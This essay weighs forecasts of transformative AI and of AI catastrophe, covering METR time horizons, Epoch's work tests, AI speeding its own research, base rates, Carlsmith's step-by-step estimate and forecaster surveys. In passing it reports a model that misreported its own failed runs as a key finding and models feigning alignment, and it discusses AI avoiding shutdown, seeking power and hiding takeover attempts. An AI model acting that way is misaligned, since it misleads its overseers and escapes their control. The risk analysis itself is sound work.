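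Like an outside view, extending this curve relies on a past record and ignores the details of how AI works, but the record is a single series of measurements rather than a set of similar cases. To get a base rate, you would collect many technologies that had once improved this quickly and count how many went through six more doublings. Without that count, the forecaster is assuming that whatever has driven the trend will continue, which only knowledge of the causes can justify.

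*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, gave a causal reason to expect slower growth. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post attributed some of this growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable share of the computing budget. The slowdown hadn't appeared by late November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

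Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, you wouldn't know when AI could replace a programmer, because you'd still need to know what horizon that requires. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year because one of Anthropic's models impressed him. (He required an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's headline figure.) At 3.6 months per doubling, the change brings the date forward by nearly six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They had started to prefer measures of how much AI speeds up programmers.

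### From tasks to jobs

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. AI companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which may be why models are so good at them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

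The research group Epoch AI gives models some of its employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work in October by the standards Epoch applies to staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. The two leading models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

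In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 17 points between them, in about a month. Epoch has also dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. These tests show that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but they don't suggest that it has stopped improving.

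Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tests.

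Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this gap undermines the forecasts. Naam puts the task length at 80% reliability at only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, far below what people infer from METR's curve. He says the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% figure has risen much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

Part of the gap is expected, because METR times skilled people who may not know the particular field, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That could explain the ninefold difference at 50% success, but not the more than thirtyfold difference at 80%.

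The growth rate is harder to dismiss. In October, OpenAI's success rate fell by 11 points when task length doubled. If it fell by another 11 points for tasks of eight to sixteen hours, it would be 24%, about the same as the rate for tasks of two to four hours in March. The task length at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, almost exactly METR's pace. This calculation is rough and doesn't cover 80% reliability, but it suggests that AI's ability to do real work may be following METR's trend from a much lower starting point.

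| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tests) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's own research) | 3.6 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 3 hours | 7 months | Spring 2032 |

Starting nine times lower than METR does delays the forecast date by about a year at the fast pace, while halving the pace from METR's starting point delays it by nearly two. Critics who show that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do now therefore shift the date less than it may seem, unless they also show that progress on real work is slower.

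A job includes more than the tasks people can specify. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, though it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects AI to take over every task people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-describe work in between. If that work takes a fifth of the time and AI does the rest instantly, the job gets done only five times as fast.

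### Can AI speed up AI research?

Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI matters more than any of these figures, because AI that could do its own research might quickly get past the remaining obstacles. The main new evidence on this is METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

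Together, these numbers suggest a large bottleneck. If AI made one part of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, an overall speed-up of 1.9 would mean that part was only about half of the process. The staff may also be exaggerating. But a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress is still large, and METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it. The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR attributes most of it to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth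 in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee runaway progress. If each improvement in AI makes the next one only slightly easier to find, while the easy ideas run out, progress slows again. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated in September that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported early evidence from another Epoch test that AI could not yet automate this work.

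### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most after METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

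Larger groups have later dates. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of these researchers had no settled forecast.

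In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered a question closer to this section's question. The average expert gave a 23% chance that by the end of 2030 the world would look most like a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

| Who | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2060 (2022) | 50% by 2047 (2023) |
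| AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2164 (2022) | 50% by 2116 (2023) |
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | 50% by late 2029 (start of 2026) | 50% by mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% by about 2030 | 50% by 2027 (November 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

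All the dates in the table moved earlier, but that trend isn't a reason to move them earlier still. Forecasters who can foresee that they will soon choose an earlier date should choose it now. Mowshowitz criticizes the recent changes on these grounds, asking why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

The AI Futures Project's change also shows how uncertain its method is. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would have sped up progress as much as METR's report implied it had. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of this model that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They also extended several simpler trends, most of which reached the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts roughly agree, but nearly all the methods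 rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has reported about itself, so if those are wrong, most of the forecasts are too. A comparison with the project's older scenario, *AI 2027*, suggests slower progress. In July the project estimated that measurable progress was at about 75% of the pace the scenario predicted, up from its earlier estimate of 65%.

None of these groups forecast transformative AI as defined here. They mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say those abilities could take decades to transform the world.

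### Ninety per cent by 2030, and one per cent

Suppose that one person gives a 90% chance to transformative AI by the end of 2030, and another gives it 1%.

A strongly modest forecaster rejects the first claim. No general-purpose technology has transformed the world within four years, and the world economy has never grown by 30% in a year, so the probability based on either record is zero, and this forecaster would think even 1% too high. The estimate would still be zero if METR's time horizon reached a working year or if machines took over all of Anthropic's research.

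A moderately modest forecaster uses the historical record only as a prior. Davidson's formula, which ignores what AI systems can do, gives a 1 to 3% chance of artificial general intelligence in the four years from 2027, as N falls from 300 to 50. Transforming the world would take longer, but research on AI is growing quickly, and the long history of growth shows that economies can accelerate. A prior between 1% and 5% seems reasonable.

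AI's test results have improved very quickly since then, but that is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, impressive models don't do much to refute the view. Rapid progress does count against the idea that AI research would stall.

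How strongly today's progress can favour the arrival of transformative AI by 2030 depends on how likely such progress looked in 2021 if transformative AI were not going to arrive by then. If that probability was one in ten, the progress can favour arrival by at most 10 to 1. The limit is 3 to 1 if the probability was one in three, and 50 to 1 if it was one in fifty.

| Prior | Evidence favours arrival 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
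|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 34% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 51% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 72% |

The range is wide because reasonable people differ about both the prior and the strength of the evidence, and the strength of the evidence matters more here. A likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 seems too high while AI still fails Epoch's work test and Anthropic's best evidence is secret. A ratio of 3 to 1 seems low after a year in which AI probably sped up its own development. A ratio near 10 to 1 gives a probability between about 9% and 34%.

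None of these combinations reaches 90%. Even with a prior of 5%, that would take a ratio of 171 to 1. The claim also requires two steps. AI has to become capable enough, perhaps by the end of 2028, and then, within about two years, the world has to change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If the two steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 95% for the result to be 90%. The AI Futures Project has expressed less confidence than that in the first step, and the record of electricity is a strong reason to doubt the second.

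Someone who says 1% needs more support than the failure of past predictions. If they give a 50% chance to AI becoming capable enough by the end of 2028, they must think there is only a 2% chance that the world would change within two years of that. The example of electricity supports such a low figure only if AI able to do all white-collar work would spread in the same way, and it might not. If there is a 20% chance that the comparison fails, and an even chance of rapid transformation if it does, the mixing method already gives 10% for the second step and 5% overall. To stay at 1%, they would need to lower the chance of AI becoming capable in time to about 10%. They could reasonably do so if they think that METR's curve is about to flatten or that progress on real work is much slower, but they would have to argue for those claims about AI.

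## What does the outside view say about AI catastrophe?

People disagree even more about whether AI will destroy humanity than about when transformative AI will arrive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability as over 95% and that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, as under 0.01%. An outside view can't settle this by itself, because people can find past cases to support almost any figure in that range.

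### Four records

Mueller's failed prophets, the record people mention most often, are hardly evidence about AI either way, because the record is a count of predictions, like taw's count of promised new worlds. Its base rate is zero, since every prediction that humanity was about to end has failed.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander suggests estimating the risk from AI by counting past inventions. There have been about a hundred major ones since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives the next one a 1/102 chance of doing so, or about 1%. However, most of those inventions couldn't have killed everyone, so including the plough and the bicycle makes AI look safer than it should. If you keep only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the rule gives 1/4, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. People have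 managed both so far, but a warhead can't plan to stop people from dismantling it, as an AI might.

One might estimate extinction risk from how long species last. A typical mammal species survives for roughly a million years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is a sensible base rate for extinction by asteroids or volcanoes, which have threatened mammals all along, but AI hasn't existed for long enough to affect it. The average also hides that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

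Alexander uses a similar pattern to argue against the count of inventions. He says that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and that the earlier species disappeared each time.

| Reference class | Cases that ended in extinction | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | 0 of about 100 | 1% |
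| Centuries in which *Homo sapiens* has existed | 0 of about 3,000 | 0.03% per century |
| More intelligent species succeeding earlier ones | About 12 of 12 | 93% |

The 93% estimate is as unreliable as the 1% estimate. Some of those earlier species probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them, and none of them designed its successor or could switch it off. More intelligent species also don't always drive less intelligent ones extinct. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, for example, and mice are still plentiful. Human groups conquered by stronger ones have often lost their power but survived. Spain destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, but millions of people still speak Nahuatl and Quechua. Even if humanity survived, permanently losing power to AI could still count as a catastrophe if the loss were grave enough.

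Suppose people do build AI far more capable than themselves, and you take a weighted average of the 1% risk from inventions and the 93% risk from successor species. If successor species get 2% of the weight, the risk is about 3%. With 10% of the weight it is 10%, and with 30% it is 29%. The risk is almost the same as the weight on successor species, so most of the disagreement is about how likely such an AI is to behave like a rival species instead of a tool. Alexander is right that arguing about base rates is as hard as arguing about AI in any other way.

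### Nobody records an extinction

If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Historians on any planet will therefore find that no invention has wiped out their species, however lucky they were to survive.

Imagine 1,000 safe planets, on which 999 civilisations survive, and 1,000 dangerous ones, on which 100 survive. All 1,099 survivors have the same record of avoiding extinction. A survivor could still reason that 91% of survivors live on safe planets, so theirs is probably safe. Some philosophers accept this argument. Others reply that nobody picked us at random from a collection of planets, and that we could never have observed our own extinction, so our survival is no evidence of safety.

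Tegmark and Bostrom found a way round this problem when they criticised the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Nobody has found a similar test for AI.

The problem affects only disasters that leave no witnesses. Someone would have recorded an invention that killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, and the list contains none. Most of the wars that Mueller's prophets feared would also have left survivors, so the failure of those predictions counts fully against forecasts of ruinous war.

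The absence of smaller disasters is also some evidence against extinction, because most dangers do limited harm many times before they do enormous harm. AI may be an exception. Karnofsky argues in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that an extremely advanced AI could avoid attempting any takeover that people might detect and stop. If so, a long period without small attempts would be only weak evidence against a large one.

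### When surprises help and when they hurt

Someone who gives up on all these records may conclude that nobody can predict what AI will do. Langosco, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* that it would be a mistake to infer from this that the chance of disaster is low.

Langosco distinguishes two kinds of situation. In a default-success case, things go well unless several things go wrong together. An airliner might crash because of bad weather, a communication failure and a skipped checklist, but any one of these would seldom be enough. In a default-failure case, things go badly unless people get almost everything right. A new computer program usually fails the first time someone runs it, and after the programmer fixes the first bug, a second crashes it again.

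People who don't understand a system should expect safety in some cases and danger in others. A passenger who knows nothing about aircraft should still expect to land safely, but if none of a company's security engineers understand its computer system, the company should expect intruders to get in.

You can see the difference by mixing a model with a prior, as before. Suppose a pessimist's model puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, a sceptic's puts it at 1%, and each model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong.

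| If the model is wrong, the risk is | Pessimist's credence | Sceptic's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (default success) | 80% | 2% |
| 80% (default failure) | 95% | 17% |

Doubt barely helps the pessimist in a default-failure case, and it raises the sceptic's estimate in both.

Langosco doesn't personally put the risk above 90%, but lists surprises that might help and could lower someone's estimate from 99% to 90%. Governments might delay AI by ten years, or researchers might get better at understanding how it works internally and produce convincing evidence of danger. Like one of Ngo's readers, Langosco thinks most technical surprises would make things worse.

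One of Langosco's arguments is weaker. He says that because new technologies have almost never threatened extinction, a credence of 90% isn't much harder to reach than one of 10%. But with a prior of one in a thousand, reaching 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to 1, and reaching 90% takes about 9,000 to 1. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes further evidence of 81 to 1, which is nearly as strong as the evidence needed to reach 10%.

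A reader objected that sceptics doubt precisely whether AI is a default-failure case, and Langosco agreed that the essay shouldn't convince them by itself. Another reader compared dangerous AI to a bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced, and which might be impossible to make or might not explode. Doubt about whether anyone can build an overwhelmingly powerful AI lowers the estimated risk, but doubt about whether anyone could control it is much less reassuring.

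### Multiplying the steps

You can also estimate the risk by listing what would have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in an April 2021 report on the period up to 2070. A post on the EA Forum gives his probabilities for the first four steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
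|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | Just under 40% | 5% |

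No step in Carlsmith's argument looks very unlikely, but multiplying them gives a total of only about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the steps in a three-step version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and thought even that was a bit low. Both men multiplied, so multiplication alone can't explain the fifteenfold difference. Soares was far more pessimistic about whether people could build safe systems. He told Carlsmith that his odds would be much better if such AI arrived after 2070.

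In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

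Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. They ignore other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of steps drives the estimated probability of any outcome towards zero.

The first mistake can be large. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and you think there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. Each step has a 95% chance of happening if it is hard and a 50% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own is therefore 72.5% likely, and multiplying five of these gives 20%. But the correct total is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 40%. If four of the steps had already happened, you would be 93% sure that AI was hard to control, and the fifth step would be 92% likely.

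The estimate also depends on which outcome you break into steps. If catastrophe has five requirements, each 80% likely, its probability is about 33%. If you instead list five requirements for survival with the same probabilities, survival is about 33% likely and catastrophe about 67%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people can also make the opposite mistake. If you list ten routes to catastrophe, give each a 10% chance, and treat them as independent, the total chance of catastrophe is about 65%. But if every route requires an AI to escape human control, and there is a 20% chance of that, the total can't be more than 20%.

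Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks listing the steps makes forecasters consider each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. A Good Judgment Project participant recalled that its best forecasters used this method all the time.

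Kaufman has the better argument. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and "fallacy" is a bad name for a method that people often use carelessly. Carlsmith conditioned each step on the earlier ones. A critic should say which of his figures is too low, as Soares did, or name a route to catastrophe that he left out.

### The confident case

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public, that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They reason that developers can't specify exactly what the systems they train will pursue, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that don't include human survival. It would then use the resources that people need to live, even if it hated no one. By the time people noticed the mistake, the AI would be too capable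 to stop.

Several reviewers agreed with much of this but thought the authors were overconfident. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to align it, and that governments should worry more. But he complained that the book treats uncertain premises as inevitable, including that any AI smarter than people will try to eliminate them. He also thought its story of an AI takeover strings together improbable events, such as a successful blackmail campaign that the authorities never notice. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also called the book's claims overconfident. A blogger called Nostream put the risk at 10 to 20%, arguing that AI might differ from the authors' picture in several ways, any of which could save us.

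Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one example of how an AI might win, which answers Marcus's point about improbable events. The AI in the story tries several plans and keeps others in reserve. Multiplying the probabilities of the events gives the probability of that particular story, which is much lower than the probability of losing to a superintelligence in some way. Marcus also describes their AI as malicious, but they expect it only to be indifferent.

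These replies give good reasons to think that an AI that wanted our resources would probably get them, but weaker reasons to think that training will almost certainly produce an AI with such goals. If you are 95% sure that it would, and 95% sure that people couldn't then stop it, your credence in catastrophe is about 90%. If you are only 60% sure of the first claim, it is 57%.

There is now some evidence about training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher at Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Today's models have sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims, but people can still catch the pretence by reading what a model has done. People may not be able to check the work of a system much cleverer than they are.

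In early 2024 this researcher listed three ways training could go catastrophically wrong. Two years later, the estimate for one of them, that learning to predict text would by itself produce a dangerous model, had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%. The largest estimate, 20–25%, was for training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for instance by running a company. Developers had done little of this, so its danger remained untested. If the three risks are independent and we use the middle of each range, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem falls only from 37% to 34%. Models' good behaviour so far is reassuring, but mostly about the problems that already seemed smaller.

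Yudkowsky's record is another reason for caution. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. It also grants that he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and that he came up with many of the early arguments.

Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He thinks disaster is likely if developers take no special precautions, but that precautions might work. Researchers might learn to read an AI's "digital brain" and detect deception. Developers might limit what an AI knows or how far ahead it plans, or use some AIs to check others. If each of these three hopes had an independent 30% chance of preventing disaster, there would be a 34% chance that all three failed. But Karnofsky thinks they all depend on companies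 moving cautiously, so they aren't independent. His hopes are a good argument against a 95% chance of takeover, but his 10% lower limit depends on his case that disaster is the default, which many forecasters reject.

### Why forecasters stay apart

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the best-known estimates from people with a record of accurate forecasting. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

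| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last row comes from a later survey that only some of the participants answered. In that smaller group, the superforecasters' estimate without the condition was 0.225%, so assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives more than quadrupled it. They still gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century.

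Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that general pessimism affected their answers. Readers noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out.

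Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. The institute therefore ran another study in the spring of 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By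 the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups did agree about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to one of a group of very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next thousand years.

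Much of this disagreement is about reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

The two groups looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The researchers give an example of how little even an informative event can change a forecast. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming development, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and to 0.4% if it didn't. Even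 at 3.4%, the sceptic's forecast would be far below that of the more worried group.

Other surveys give higher numbers, partly because they cover more than extinction. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey with a similar question, given to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, but people who choose to attend such events are probably more worried than most.

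The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. It asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert says 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. In these experts' judgement, evidence of fast progress is therefore also evidence of greater danger.

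### "95% doom" and "under 1%"

Strong modesty rejects both the 0.5% and the 95% estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but whether they are too high or too low depends on the reference class. The probability is zero if the class is failed prophecies or past inventions, and 100% if it is successor species.

A moderately modest forecaster can give each class some weight and then consider the evidence. The table does this for the risk of catastrophe if people build AI far more capable than themselves. It uses two guesses about the evidence. One is that the arguments for catastrophe favour it by 5 to 1, the same limit as in the earlier example of arguments that would turn up anyway. The other is that the fairly good behaviour of current models favours safety by 2 to 1.

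| Weight on successor species | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 13% |
| 20% | 19% | 38% |
| 50% | 47% | 69% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% |

Nobody in this table reaches 95%. To get there, you would have to put about 95% of the weight on the successor species or treat the arguments as far stronger evidence. Yudkowsky would treat them as stronger evidence because he thinks they are correct. Other people have less reason to, since many who know the arguments well remain unconvinced. If "95% doom" means an unconditional 95% chance of catastrophe by 2100, it also requires at least a 95% chance that dangerously capable AI will exist by then, so someone who puts that chance at only 90% can't consistently forecast 95% doom.

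A probability under 1% is easier to defend for the next few years, since even the tournament's AI experts gave extinction by 2030 only a 0.02% chance. Defending it for the whole century takes more confidence than it seems to. On the numbers above, someone who expects such AI to arrive can stay under 1% only by giving the successor-species comparison no more than about 1% of the weight and treating the arguments as no evidence at all.

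A sceptic could instead say, as many in the 2023 study did, that AI will gain power too slowly to cause a catastrophe before 2100. Suppose the risk is 0.5% if that is right and 20% if it is wrong. The sceptic then has to be more than 97% sure of the slow pace to put the overall risk below 1%. That would have been a bold claim in 2023, and it is bolder now that AI is probably speeding up its own development.

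### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody knew what printing would do when it began, and he thinks it was still right to go ahead with printing and with fire. He thinks we should "take the plunge" with AI too, because people who reason at length about AI and extinction only give themselves an illusion of predictability.

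Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and that would be a reason to worry. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% probability wouldn't make us safer, because those things needn't be equally likely.

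His own rule for complete ignorance has a similar weakness. He says you should give a statement 50% if you know nothing about it. But someone who knew nothing about AI could then give 50% to extinction, 50% to lasting prosperity and 50% to nothing much changing, which adds up to 150%. He doesn't rely on this rule for AI, though. He gives extinction a 33% chance after thinking about it for years, and he wants Cowen to name a number too.

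It is hard to decide how much precautions are worth without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a safety programme costs a trillion dollars, a little under 1% of the world's yearly output, and lowers the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9%. With about eight billion people alive, that saves eight million lives on average, at $125,000 each. American regulators often approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. By that standard, the programme would be worth its price even if it had only a one in ten chance of working. A proposal to stop AI altogether would be harder to evaluate, because it might also delay cures for diseases, or fail because some countries ignored it.

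IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The experts in the 2026 survey gave AI only a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress is rapid. But regulators inspect aircraft at risks below 10%, and several of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing human extinction.
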